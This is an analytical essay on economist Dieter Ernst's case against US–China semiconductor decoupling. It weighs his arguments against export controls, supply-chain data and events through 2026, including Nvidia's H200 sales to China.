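# Dieter Ernst's arguments against US–China technology decoupling and supply-chain geopolitics

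## Dieter Ernst and the meaning of decoupling in the chip industry

Dieter Ernst is an economist who has written about the electronics industry, and Asia's place in it, since the 1980s. Between 2016 and 2021 he focused on China's attempt to build its own chip industry and the growing US effort to keep advanced chips, and the means of making them, from China. He argues that chips and artificial intelligence (AI) are produced by networks of firms in many countries, that cutting China out of those networks also damages the United States, and that both countries would gain more from cooperation than from what he calls a technology war. Cutting China out is usually called "decoupling", but people use the term for anything from a ban on one type of processor to the end of nearly all technology trade between the two countries. Some of the disagreement about whether decoupling is possible, or wise,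 therefore arises because people mean different things by it.

### Career and writings

Ernst earned his doctorate in economics at the University of Bremen. According to a 2011 biography, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Dr. Dieter Ernst*, he had earlier been research director of the Berkeley Roundtable on the International Economy, a research group at the University of California; senior adviser to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies; and professor of international business at Copenhagen Business School. By 2001 he was a senior fellow at the East-West Center, a research institute in Honolulu founded by the US Congress and partly funded by the US government. By 2018 he was a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and kept an adjunct post in Honolulu.

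Ernst's publications in RePEc's economics index (*Dieter Ernst*) begin with a 1975 article on arms production. Later work covers Japanese electronics firms in East Asia, small Taiwanese computer makers, Korean and Malaysian suppliers and, from 2003, the move of chip design to Asia. He was not sceptical about China's prospects when he began studying the country, and a 2011 piece listed on his ITIF page (*Dieter Ernst*) calls its innovation policy a wake-up call for America.

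His argument about chips, China and the United States is spread over seven texts:

- **2016:** a working paper for the East-West Center, *China's bold strategy for semiconductors*, whose subtitle asks whether that strategy will be a zero-sum game or a catalyst for cooperation.
- **May 2018:** a commentary, Ernst (2018), which describes the Chinese threat in AI as exaggerated and the US restrictions then under discussion as self-destructive.
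- **May 2019:** an interview with a trade publication, EE Times' *China vs. US* (2019), just after field research in China's AI industry.
- **March 2020:** a special report for CIGI, *Competing in Artificial Intelligence Chips* (2020), which draws on that field research.
- **April 2020:** a newspaper article on the same theme, the South China Morning Post's *China may forge ahead of the US in AI chip race*.
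- **June 2020:** a commentary that condenses the report, Ernst (2020), and takes in the US rules of that spring.
- **2021:** a CIGI paper on chip supply chains and foreign policy, *Supply Chain Regulation in the Service of Geopolitics*.

The 2021 paper is Ernst's latest known text on the subject, and it predates the much wider US controls of October 2022. His author page at the South China Morning Post, *Dieter Ernst*, lists nothing after April 2020.

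### How production networks spread knowledge

These texts rest on the idea of the global production network, which Ernst developed with Linsu Kim, a professor of management at Korea University, in *Global production networks, knowledge diffusion, and local capability formation* (2002), about twenty years before the latest of them. A global production network is a group of firms in several countries that share the design, making and sale of a product, usually led by one large company, which Ernst and Kim call the flagship. An older kind of multinational built plants abroad to avoid tariffs or hire cheap labour, whereas a flagship divides its work and places each piece wherever someone does it best, often with firms it does not own. In a more detailed working-paper version, Ernst and Kim (2001) give the example of Cisco, the networking equipment maker, whose network included 32 manufacturing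 plants. The suppliers were formally independent, but each had gone through a long certification to meet Cisco's requirements.

These networks spread fast but only to a limited number of places, a pattern Ernst and Kim call concentrated dispersion. At the time, firms assembled personal computers in many countries and bought keyboards almost anywhere. Memory chips and displays came mainly from Japan, Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. Microprocessors came from a few Intel plants, two smaller American firms and one Taiwanese newcomer. Parts that were harder to make came from fewer places. Two decades later, the same pattern explains the chokepoints in the AI chip trade, which are steps with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can block everyone downstream.

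The flagship passes on knowledge along with its orders because it needs suppliers that can meet its specifications. Electronics products last six months or less on the market, so the flagship has no time to wait while a supplier works things out alone. Some of what it passes on is explicit knowledge in blueprints, manuals and specifications. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and practising and can hardly write down. When General Electric decided to buy microwave ovens from Samsung, it sent its own engineers to Korea to explain the specifications and teach the engineering details, free of charge. Ernst and Kim also list channels over which the flagship has little control. Suppliers take foreign products apart, buy machines that embody new techniques, and hire engineers who trained abroad.

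What a supplier learns depends on its absorptive capacity, meaning what it already knows and how hard it tries. Ernst and Kim consider effort the more important of the two. Samsung, for example, raised its research spending from $8.5 million in 1980 to $1.3 billion in 1999. Flagships have more power than suppliers in these networks and can drop them at short notice. The small firms at the bottom, which serve as spare capacity and a way to push prices down, seldom learn much without help from public policy.

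If this account is right, a government that cuts a trade link also cuts a channel of learning, and both sides may lose once the supplier has knowledge to offer in return. But a late ban can achieve less, because suppliers keep the knowledge they have already absorbed. By 2018 Ernst was writing that it was too late to block China's rise in advanced technology. The same account can also support his opponents, since those who regard the supplier's government as a military rival worry about a network that carries know-how to suppliers. In an undated paper on digital networks, Ernst recognized that the effects could go either way, expecting the growing mobility of knowledge to have far-reaching implications for "international cooperation and conflict".

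### One AI chip, from design to use

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running AI models. A well-known example is Nvidia's H100, whose route through the supply network shows how much of that network lies outside any single country.

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chip but does not manufacture it. Its engineers cannot lay out billions of transistors by hand, so they use electronic design automation (EDA), software that turns a description of what the chip should do into a layout a factory can print. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, names three market leaders in this software: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, which is German and American.

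Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and the most advanced ones come from a single Dutch company, ASML. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) argue that this gives Europe great leverage. Other chipmaking tools come from Tokyo Electron in Japan and from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. CSIS lists an American firm, Cymer, as the leading maker of the light sources used in lithography machines, so the buyer of a Dutch machine still depends on US suppliers.

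Chips are fabricated at foundries, companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. Leading AI chips have mostly been made by TSMC in Taiwan. China's largest foundry is SMIC. In April 2020 Ernst put it more than three years behind in leading-edge process technology, and in June he reported the view of industry experts that it would need a decade to catch up with TSMC. The two figures are compatible because TSMC would keep advancing while SMIC tried to close the gap. The Portulans Institute's *China's Critical Technology Surge* (2025) cited an estimate that China lagged by about five years, and by more in chipmaking equipment.

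A processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which makers build by stacking layers of memory and placing the stack close to the processor. According to CSIS, the Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung had 53 and 38 percent of that market in 2023, and the American firm Micron had the remaining 9 percent.

The next step is packaging, in which a plant mounts the finished chip in a protective housing and adds its external connections. China has done best in assembly and packaging, though the Portulans Institute classes them among the lower-value parts of the chain. Fitting high-bandwidth memory to an AI processor is also much harder than ordinary assembly.

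The finished chip goes into a data centre that may be anywhere, and its users may be in another country. Bresnick (2026) reports in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba train language models on advanced US chips in data centres in third countries. China is also an enormous customer for chips of all kinds. Ernst wrote in a trade-press article in May 2016 that China absorbed 40 percent of the world's semiconductor shipments and that its electronics factories imported at least 80 percent of the chips they used.

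### Decoupling, de-risking and technology war

Decoupling means cutting the trade, investment and knowledge links between two economies. A full decoupling would cut nearly all of them. American design software would no longer run in Chinese design offices, chips packaged in China would no longer end up in American servers, and Chinese graduates would no longer join American laboratories. Fortune's *Inside the Trade War's Tech Battle* (2019) describes a conference in Guangzhou in November 2019 where the speakers agreed that a full decoupling could not, or at least should not, happen. The practical obstacle is that each side would need its own version of every step in the route just described. According to CSIS's *Supply Chain Sovereignty and Globalization*, no country, including China, could afford that.

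Partial decoupling cuts some links and leaves the rest. The Biden administration's slogan for it was "small yard, high fence," meaning strict rules for a small set of technologies and ordinary trade for the others. Under the administration's first rules, a Chinese company could no longer buy an H100 chip but could still buy less advanced American chips and manufacturing tools.

A government or company that de-risks, by contrast, wants to depend less on a supplier that might fail it or turn hostile, but it may go on trading with that supplier as before. A carmaker that buys its chips in Taiwan and adds a second source in Germany has de-risked without decoupling. The European Union's chip policy is a form of de-risking. In *The Economy–Security Nexus*, Farrand writes that the European Commission wants fewer external dependencies so that the EU can better withstand shocks.

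Ernst uses "technology war" to mean a government's use of trade, investment and licensing rules to hold back a rival's technology, as when the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company Huawei off from American chips. Such a war can cause full or partial decoupling, but decoupling has other causes too. For example, Bresnick reports that Chinese officials have told data centres in China to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, which reduces supply links between the two countries without any American rule requiring it.

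Ernst relies on the terms "technology war" and "technology warfare". In the 2019 interview with EE Times, he spoke of an "outbreak of open technology warfare" and expected its damage to be more serious and lasting than the media assumed. Dan Ciuriak, a Canadian trade economist whom Ernst cites, also uses the phrase in *Supply Chains are No Place for Politics*. Ernst uses "decoupling" for the unravelling of trade, investment and knowledge networks between the United States and China. In both the April article and the June commentary of 2020, he called it real but "porous and meandering". That is close to partial decoupling, but he was describing an open-ended process, whereas "small yard, high fence" implies that someone has set its limits. His commentaries and the newspaper article do not distinguish full from partial decoupling. Nor do they mention de-risking, a word in the full title of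 Ciuriak's 2023 paper *The Economics of Supply Chain Politics*, which appeared two years after Ernst's last known text. The summary above his newspaper article, which an editor may have written, uses "techno-nationalism", the view that a nation's security and standing require it to control key technologies itself.

### US controls on China, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 the Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which controlled US technology may go only under licence. This cut the company off from key US chips, as CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* recounts. The department later added China's leading AI start-ups to the list. In April 2020 it restricted sales to Chinese companies with known military links, and in May it began to require licences from foreign foundries that used American software or equipment to make chips for Huawei,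 a rule aimed chiefly at TSMC. Ernst's June commentary covers all these measures. He was most troubled by a provision that could treat the mere transfer of information to a foreign national as an export. Ernst wrote that blocking the exchange of knowledge in this way "cuts off the lifeblood of the global AI industry".

The controls that the Biden administration announced on 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole. They banned the sale of advanced chipmaking equipment and advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Wilse-Samson explains in *High Technology Competition* that they also covered goods made abroad with American technology, under the foreign direct product rule. The controls also barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip plants, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* (2025) notes. This last ban bears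 most directly on Ernst's work with Kim, because tacit knowledge moves between factories through visiting engineers.

The US government then tightened the controls twice. In October 2023 it banned the A800 and H800, slightly weakened chips that Nvidia had released for the Chinese market, and extended the restrictions to 43 more countries to stop resale. In 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory, applied its controls to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment, and put another 140 companies on the Entity List.

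The second Trump administration has partly reversed course. China had restricted its exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, and in October 2025 the two presidents agreed on a one-year truce. According to the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, the truce removed most of the tariffs and allowed rare-earth shipments to resume. Washington has since lifted its controls on the H200, a more capable Nvidia chip than the H100. Bresnick, who opposes the relaxation, wrote that as of 15 June 2026 Beijing had not approved imports of the H200, and that Chinese officials were considering it for advanced research while telling AI laboratories to use domestic chips for running finished models. The administration has also tightened some controls. *Demystifying America's Chips War With China*, an undated opinion piece from the Daily Caller News Foundation, defends its decision to restrict access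 to advanced US chips for Chinese companies operating outside mainland China, which is how ByteDance and Alibaba had been getting computing power.

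## Why Ernst thinks full decoupling is costly and unlikely

Ernst's argument starts from his findings on China's dependence on American chips. For his March 2020 report, *Competing in Artificial Intelligence Chips*, he did field research in 2019 in cooperation with Tsinghua University in Beijing. He studied Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu, three large companies that had begun to design AI chips, and a small group of AI chip "unicorns", start-ups worth more than a billion dollars. He wanted to know whether China could replace the chips it bought from the United States, by making its own or buying elsewhere.

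Ernst concluded that China could not quickly replace the foreign chips it used for AI. AI needs data, algorithms and computing power, but research on China's AI strategy had focused on data, which China had in abundance, and assumed that China could always buy the chips. Ernst found that the AI applications of China's leading technology firms had until recently run on foreign chips, most of them from a few American designers.

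This dependence grew out of a division of labour. Chinese universities and public institutes did the AI research, some of it at the frontier, while companies built applications for the home market. As long as the companies could buy foreign technology, they had little reason to pay for their own research. A 2020 review of the report in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, mentions two further weaknesses. Most of the chip start-ups made processors for inference (running a finished model), which is technically easier than training. Industry experts also thought that only HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, could compete with the American leaders on equal terms. But HiSilicon relied on TSMC to make its most advanced chips, and the American rule of May 2020 targeted that link.

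Ernst did not set out his case against decoupling as a numbered argument, but his texts from 2018 to 2020 rest on four premises:

1. American chip firms depend on sales to China, and those sales help pay for their research.
2. AI advances through the exchange of people and knowledge, which controls cut.
3. It is too late to block China's rise in advanced technology.
4. American industry and universities resist decoupling, so it will remain partial.

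If all four of Ernst's arguments hold, full decoupling would make the United States lose money and ideas, would not stop China, and would probably not happen.

### Sales to China and American research

According to figures ChinaTalk quotes from the report, China accounted for 67 percent of Qualcomm's revenue, 57 percent of Micron's and 49 percent of Broadcom's. These figures probably overstate the firms' dependence on Chinese consumers, because chipmakers usually record revenue by place of delivery, and Chinese factories put many of the chips into phones and computers for export. A ban on deliveries would still reduce sales of those chips, at least until the factories moved. The ChinaTalk review adds that American chip firms reinvest nearly a fifth of their revenue in research and development (R&D), so a large fall in sales would in time weaken them against foreign rivals unless the government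 made up the difference.

How large might the loss be? ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) offers an estimate. ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a Washington think tank that wants as few chip export controls as possible. Its model uses figures for 2024:

- World chip sales were $631 billion, and China accounted for 24 percent of demand, or $151 billion.
- American firms supplied 50.7 percent of that demand, or about $77 billion. Full decoupling would wipe out this revenue.
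- American chip firms spent 17.7 percent of their revenue on R&D, and 17.7 percent of $77 billion is about $14 billion.

The industry spent $56 billion on R&D that year, so it would lose about a quarter. Milder forms of decoupling cost less:

| Scenario | China revenue lost | Lost sales, first year | Lost R&D, first year | Lost R&D, tenth year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity List only | 10% | $7.7 billion | about $1 billion | $1.7 billion |
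| Partial | 25% | $19.2 billion | about $3 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Considerable | 50% | $38.4 billion | about $7 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Full | 100% | $76.7 billion | about $14 billion | $16.6 billion |

ITIF assumes that R&D stays a constant share of revenue, although it says that the share generally falls when revenue does, so the real loss of R&D could be larger. It also assumes that American firms have the same share of the Chinese market for every type of chip, which it admits is a simplification. It divides the lost sales among other countries' firms in proportion to their present market shares, so Chinese firms gain only $9 billion of the $77 billion, while Korean firms gain $21 billion. Chinese firms would presumably gain more if their government were determined to favour them. CSIS's *The Costs of U.S.-China Semiconductor Decoupling* reports an older Boston Consulting Group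 estimate that American firms would lose 37 percent of their revenue under a complete ban, compared with the 24 percent that ITIF's figures imply.

The assumption that matters most is easy to miss. Written out in full, the calculation is:

*lost R&D = 17.7% × lost sales to China × the share of those sales that no other buyer replaces*

ITIF in effect sets the last term at 100 percent. That is wrong for the most advanced AI chips, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (early 2025). Nvidia had been unable to meet demand since 2022, so any chip it did not sell to China went to another customer, usually an American one. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to take more of their money. The shortage has continued. *American AI Companies Can't Get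 Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, describes chip production as a binding constraint on new AI computing capacity, because new factories take years to build.

While the shortage lasts, a ban on selling top AI chips to China does very little harm to American research. But ITIF's $77 billion figure covers everything from memory to sensors, and a company that makes analog chips for Chinese appliances may have no other customers waiting. Ernst's premise is therefore a weak argument against narrow controls on AI chips but a much better one against full decoupling.

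The argument may also become stronger if the shortage ends. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, argues that large demand lets firms cut costs, fund research and justify bigger plants, and that no single Western market can match China's scale. Rhodium wants allied countries to pool their demand, which is a different remedy from selling more to China.

### The exchange of people and knowledge

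Ernst thinks the United States led in AI because ideas moved easily between universities, start-ups and projects funded by the Defense Department, and because American companies could hire the best graduates of American universities, many of them Chinese. Ernst (2018) argued that American researchers also needed contact with China's growing pool of talent. At the 2017 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, researchers based in China presented nearly as many papers as those based in the United States.

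Political tension disrupted such contact in many small ways. ChinaTalk describes a Huawei researcher who had to give a conference talk remotely because of a US travel ban and received rousing applause. Western universities were also turning down Huawei's money. *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, finds that decoupling is eroding the global links on which Chinese AI has long relied.

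The Chinese AI company DeepSeek is the hardest case for this premise. By January 2025 it had models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024, and CSIS reports that its technical team had trained almost entirely in China. DeepSeek published its methods in detail, and American firms began to adapt them within weeks. Knowledge also seems to have moved the other way. OpenAI suspects DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model on the answers of another company's model. None of this required anyone to change jobs or get a visa. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists open-source technology, research and development, and training for Chinese staff among the parts of the chip supply chain that remain open to China.

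Papers and software carry explicit knowledge, but chipmaking depends far more on the tacit knowledge that Ernst and Kim described. Industry sources told CSIS that in early 2020 ASML was about to ship its most advanced lithography machines to China, and that SMIC planned to work with European research laboratories on how to use them. Export controls blocked the shipment, and SMIC has had to manage without the machines. So controls can cut an important channel of learning, as Ernst said, but China bears most of the loss here, and his argument holds only if the United States loses too. American firms' gains from DeepSeek's papers are better evidence for an American loss, because the firms would lose those gains if Chinese companies stopped publishing. The chip controls have not so far caused Chinese companies to do that.

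### Is it too late to block China's rise?

Ernst's 2018 claim that it was too late to block China fits poorly with his other statements. In the same commentary, he called the Chinese threat exaggerated and listed China's weaknesses in algorithms, chip design and chip fabrication. In June 2020 he wrote that China would need years to become independent in leading-edge AI chips. China has to buy its most important component from a handful of foreign suppliers, so it seems those suppliers' governments can still block it.

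Ernst probably used "block" to mean "stop for good", since he accepted in his South China Morning Post article that American restrictions would "no doubt slow" China's progress in AI and semiconductors. If so, he and many supporters of the controls agree about what the controls can do. CSIS also writes that they can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the goal as pushing China back as far as possible while the United States builds up its own computing power. They disagree about how much a delay is worth, and the claim that China will eventually succeed does not settle that question.

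The delay in chipmaking has been considerable. The industry experts Ernst cited in June 2020 expected SMIC to catch up with TSMC in a decade, or by about 2030. Ernst had put the gap at more than three years, and much of it should have closed by 2026 if that forecast were on course. Yet ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) put it at about five years, and the Portulans Institute was still using that estimate in December 2025. Ernst's and ITIF's estimates may not measure quite the same thing, but comparing them gives no sign that SMIC is gaining on TSMC.

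CSIS gives some of the reasons for SMIC's slow progress. SMIC has made chips of the 7-nanometre generation since July 2021 (smaller numbers mean newer technology), but by early 2025 only about a fifth of the AI chips on each wafer were fully functional. Without ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, SMIC will probably remain at 7 nanometres, or at a flawed version of the next generation, for many years. ASML's chief executive expects the ban on these machines to leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West. The estimate of a decade from 2020 now looks optimistic, though it is partly unfair to judge it by later events, because nobody in 2020 could have known about the American controls of 2022. But if those controls explain the slow progress, it was not too late to hold SMIC back.

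China is also not close to supplying itself with chips in general. According to ITIF, Chinese firms sold $28 billion of chips worldwide in 2024, while China's demand was $151 billion. Even if they had sold all of those chips in China, they would have met less than a fifth of that demand.

Chinese AI chips have nevertheless improved. DeepSeek reportedly found that Huawei's Ascend 910C had about 60 percent of the performance of Nvidia's H100 for running models, but was unattractive for training them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Huawei's latest system for linking chips has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, though the gap used to be much larger. Chinese chip companies can also raise money more easily. In 2020 China's stock exchanges generally required three years of profits before a company could list, which discouraged spending on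 research. The chip start-up Moore Threads has since listed in China, and its shares rose 425 percent on the first day (Taipei Times, 2026).

The gap in AI models has been far smaller. A CSIS comparison of DeepSeek's January 2025 models with the best American models of mid-2024 implies a lag of about half a year. CSIS also credits DeepSeek with breakthroughs of its own.

On models, Ernst's 2018 claim has held up well, but China's success owes a good deal to foreign hardware that the controls failed to cut off. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on Nvidia H800s. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei had used shell companies to get more than two million AI chip dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside a processor, from TSMC. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that the bans on advanced chips were.

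### Resistance in the United States

Ernst expected some technology links between the US and China to survive because powerful Americans wanted to keep them. In June 2020, few American chip firms had moved their affiliates out of China. He thought resistance from industry and research universities might lead Washington to introduce its restrictions gradually, rather than in a "massively destructive big push".

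Nvidia's response to the October 2022 controls shows how a company can keep selling to China despite restrictions. The rules limited both a chip's processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia builds its chips with tiny electrical fuses so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacture. It blew some of these fuses on its A100 to bring the connection speed just under the limit, which allowed it to sell the modified chip in China as the A800. The administration took a year to close this gap, although former government officials told CSIS that officials knew within about two months that such sales would defeat the purpose of the rules. Nvidia's sales to China in that year exceeded $9 billion, though this includes chips with little use in AI. Other American firms have also kept growing there. World Trade Scanner's *US Semiconductor Firms Deepen China Exposure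 Despite Tech Restrictions* cites figures from the research firm Hurun showing growth of 24 percent for AMD and 34 percent for Analog Devices.

But resistance did not prevent the October 2022 controls, which were closer to a big push than Ernst had expected. Some of the remaining gaps in the controls have little to do with lobbying. The bureau that enforces US export controls has fewer than 600 employees for all goods and all countries, and CSIS cites an investigation that found eight networks smuggling Nvidia chips into China, each with deals worth more than $100 million. Beijing cuts links too, and American lobbyists have little influence over its decisions. In 2023 it banned the American company Micron's products from critical infrastructure, and according to ITIF, Micron now intends to stop supplying server chips to China.

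### The test of Nvidia's licensed sales

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200 to China. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire calls it the most powerful AI chip that Washington had ever approved for sale there, and argues that the controls should have stayed. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the government began to consider export applications one by one, subject to security conditions. The chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States, where they incurred a 25 percent tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

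By late August Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China but still forecast no data-centre revenue there (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). In the quarter to 25 October it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips, compared with an average of a little over $4 billion a quarter from all products sold to Chinese customers in the year to January 2025. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume.

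Kress gave no reason. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, notes that the sales had American export approval. The obstacle may well have been in Beijing, which had restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology. According to AsiaOne, about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received only about 10,000. But Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Washington had issued new export rules the day before Kress spoke, so China's import restrictions may not be the whole explanation.

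"Porous and meandering" describes these events well, but it would describe almost any series of openings and closures, so it is hard to refute. Ernst's explanation, that American industry would keep decoupling partial, is easier to test. Huang did lobby for months before the rules changed in January, but the change also followed a summit between Trump and Xi and brought the US government tariff revenue. It looks at least as much like a bargain between governments as a victory for industry. Chinese companies faced growing demand for computing power when the shipments stopped. If Beijing's restrictions stopped them, neither that demand nor Nvidia's earlier lobbying was enough to keep the trade going.

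Another of Ernst's predictions fits the episode better. In April 2020 he wrote that American chip firms were losing their status as trustworthy suppliers, the kind of lasting damage he had predicted in his EE Times interview. A customer that has lost a supplier once may not come back when the ban ends, and this seems to have happened to Nvidia, judging by the chips in Hong Kong. It is uncertain how much of the loss is due to American policy. Ernst pointed out that the Chinese government was already pushing for self-reliance in AI before the Trump administration's first restrictions, so Nvidia might have lost part of this market anyway.

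## Supply-chain rules as tools of foreign policy, and the place of US allies

*Supply Chain Regulation in the Service of Geopolitics*, a 40-page paper, is Ernst's last known text on chips. CIGI published it in August 2021, when carmakers were short of chips and both Washington and Beijing were reworking their policies. Supply-chain regulation includes government reviews, subsidies, standards, investment rules and export controls, all of which shape where firms produce and with whom. The extracts in Canada Commons, an online library of policy documents, cover American supply-chain policy, a Senate bill and China's attempts to protect itself from disruption. They do not discuss Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan, and they contain no recommendations by Ernst.

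### Reliable supply and rivalry

On 24 February 2021 President Biden ordered a 100-day review of the supply chains for chips, rare earths and some other goods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With computer chips scarce, Biden orders supply chain review* (2021). That week Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, called chip manufacturing "a dangerous weak spot in our economy and in our national security". Ernst's paper describes the order as meant to protect American technological leadership and national security, a much broader aim than getting chips to carmakers. He saw such policies as a return to a kind of economic nationalism that had long had support across the political spectrum. Administrations of both parties later tightened the controls on China, which supports his view on that point.

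The White House published the 250-page review on 8 June. It urged Congress to pay for new chip factories and research, according to Communications Daily's *'Take the Lead' on Chip Shortage* (2021). The Senate passed its United States Innovation and Competition Act on the same day, according to EY's *Overview of Senate Competition Bill & White House Supply Chain Report* (2021). The bill, which the industry association welcomed (Semiconductor Digest), contained $52 billion for chip research, design and manufacturing. Ernst described it as a wide-ranging package focused on China. It also contained plans to attract more students to important fields and trade measures, such as renewing a programme that lowers tariffs for developing countries. Congress approved the chip money in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022.

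In the extracts, Ernst does not separate two possible aims of these policies, making supply more reliable and getting ahead of China. The legal scholars Anthea Roberts and Nicolas Lamp did so a few months later in Fortune (2021). They offered a useful test, which is whether a government would let Chinese and Western producers belong to the same supply chain. A government that only wants reliable supply should allow this, because joint supply chains could help to end a shortage, but one that mainly wants to avoid relying on a rival will refuse, and parallel Chinese and Western chains will emerge. Roberts and Lamp thought the United States was mostly in the second position.

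Subsidies and export controls differ a good deal on this test. A subsidized factory in Arizona adds to the supply of chips whatever Congress's motive for funding it, while an export control adds no supply and may reduce investment. Bown (2021) argues that the early US controls discouraged companies from building chip plants in the United States because American producers faced limits that no other country imposed. A government that uses both subsidies and controls may therefore pay companies to build at home while giving them a reason to build elsewhere.

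Some American analysts would reject the distinction. CSIS's *Strengthening a Transnational Semiconductor Industry* treats reducing China's role as part of making a supply chain resilient and trustworthy. This makes sense if China is a likely cause of disruption, but it does little to protect against a fire at a Japanese chip plant or a drought in Taiwan.

### China's fear of disruption

Chinese officials had the same worry about the United States. Ernst cites Jiang Jinquan, director of the Communist Party's Central Policy Research Office, who argued that China's technology sector was too vulnerable to disruptions caused by policy decisions. In 2020, Ernst had reached much the same view of China's AI industry.

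Ernst examined one Chinese response, a national committee for chip standards. Che reports in the South China Morning Post that the industry ministry put the proposal out for public comment in early 2021, with the stated aim of supporting the industry's healthy development. The planned committee had 90 members, including Huawei, ZTE and SMIC, according to Inside Trade's *China launches semiconductor standards group seen as part of decoupling effort*. Ernst's paper draws on April 2021 interviews with industry experts, who expected the committee's work to include standards for assessing chips.

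Such standards could make it easier to replace foreign chips, because a common test would help a phone maker find out whether a Chinese supplier's chip is as good as the one it uses now. But testing does not improve the chip, and the analysts Inside Trade cites expected the committee to increase competition in simple chips more than in advanced ones. The committee was also slow to start, as the ministry formally established it only in April 2023 (Global Times' *China establishes national semiconductor standards committee to further advance industry development*, 2023). At its meeting in April 2026, the chair was still calling for faster work on standards for the whole chain (SESEC's *SAC/TC599 Standards Week Reviews Integrated Circuits Standardization Efforts*, 2026).

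Beijing has since taken a blunter approach. In November 2025, according to Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, China began requiring state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips. The rule protects the data centres against another American ban, but it also closes part of the market to American companies, so outsiders can hardly tell from the rule alone whether fear or ambition motivated it.

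### How an American rule stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei

When the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, it restricted what American companies could sell to Huawei. Bown considers such a measure bound to fail by itself, because Huawei could replace the American chips in its 5G equipment with chips from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan or Europe. American companies lost the sales, and Huawei kept making the equipment. The most powerful American rule of the period Ernst wrote about governed sales between a Taiwanese company and a Chinese one.

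Huawei's own chips avoided the restriction too:

1. HiSilicon, Huawei's design arm, designed a chip in China with American software.
2. TSMC made the chip in Taiwan, using American machines along with Dutch and Japanese ones.
3. TSMC sent the finished chip to Huawei. No American company was a party to the sale, and the chip never entered the United States.

In May 2020 the Commerce Department began requiring foreign companies to get an American licence to make chips for Huawei if either the design software or the factory's equipment was American. TSMC could not do without American equipment, so it dropped Huawei as a customer and stopped shipping to it in September. Ernst (2020) called the rule a significant extension of US trade law beyond the country's borders.

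The legal tool is the foreign direct product rule, which the United States has since greatly expanded. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (2025) explains that a December 2024 version covers foreign chipmaking equipment if it contains any chip of US origin. A chip counts as American if an American machine helped to make it, a definition that CSIS says covers effectively all chips.

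Ernst wrote about the decoupling of networks, and in that sense the ban on TSMC's sales to Huawei counts as decoupling between the United States and China. American know-how had been reaching Huawei inside the chips that TSMC made, until the rule stopped those sales. If decoupling means only cutting the direct links between two economies, the rule decoupled China from Taiwan, even though it was an American move in what Ernst calls the technology war. In trade statistics it would appear as a fall in Taiwan's exports to China, while TSMC went on buying machines from California. Ernst's wider use of the word is reasonable, but it makes decoupling harder to measure because figures for trade between the United States and China will miss part of it.

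The case also limits Ernst's argument that American companies would resist decoupling because they would lose sales in China. The first company to lose a large customer here was Taiwanese, and American toolmakers had much less reason to object, at least in the short run. Their risk comes later, if buyers start to avoid American tools. CSIS (2024) finds that China is doing this quickly, partly because it expects new controls, and is buying more from both its own suppliers and those in other countries. Fuller (2021), in *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits*, had warned that wider sanctions would make foreign firms more willing to help China. He added that avoiding American technology would be hard even with that help, because China was very weak in chipmaking equipment and design software.

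### The case for acting with allies

In 2020, Ernst asked whether China could replace American AI chips with other imports. The answer depends heavily on US allies and partners, but he wrote little about them as policymakers. In his June 2020 commentary, he wrote that the technology war had already harmed countries around the world, but he addressed his advice to leaders in Washington and Beijing. He mentioned Taiwan as the place where TSMC makes chips and did not mention Japan, the Netherlands or South Korea.

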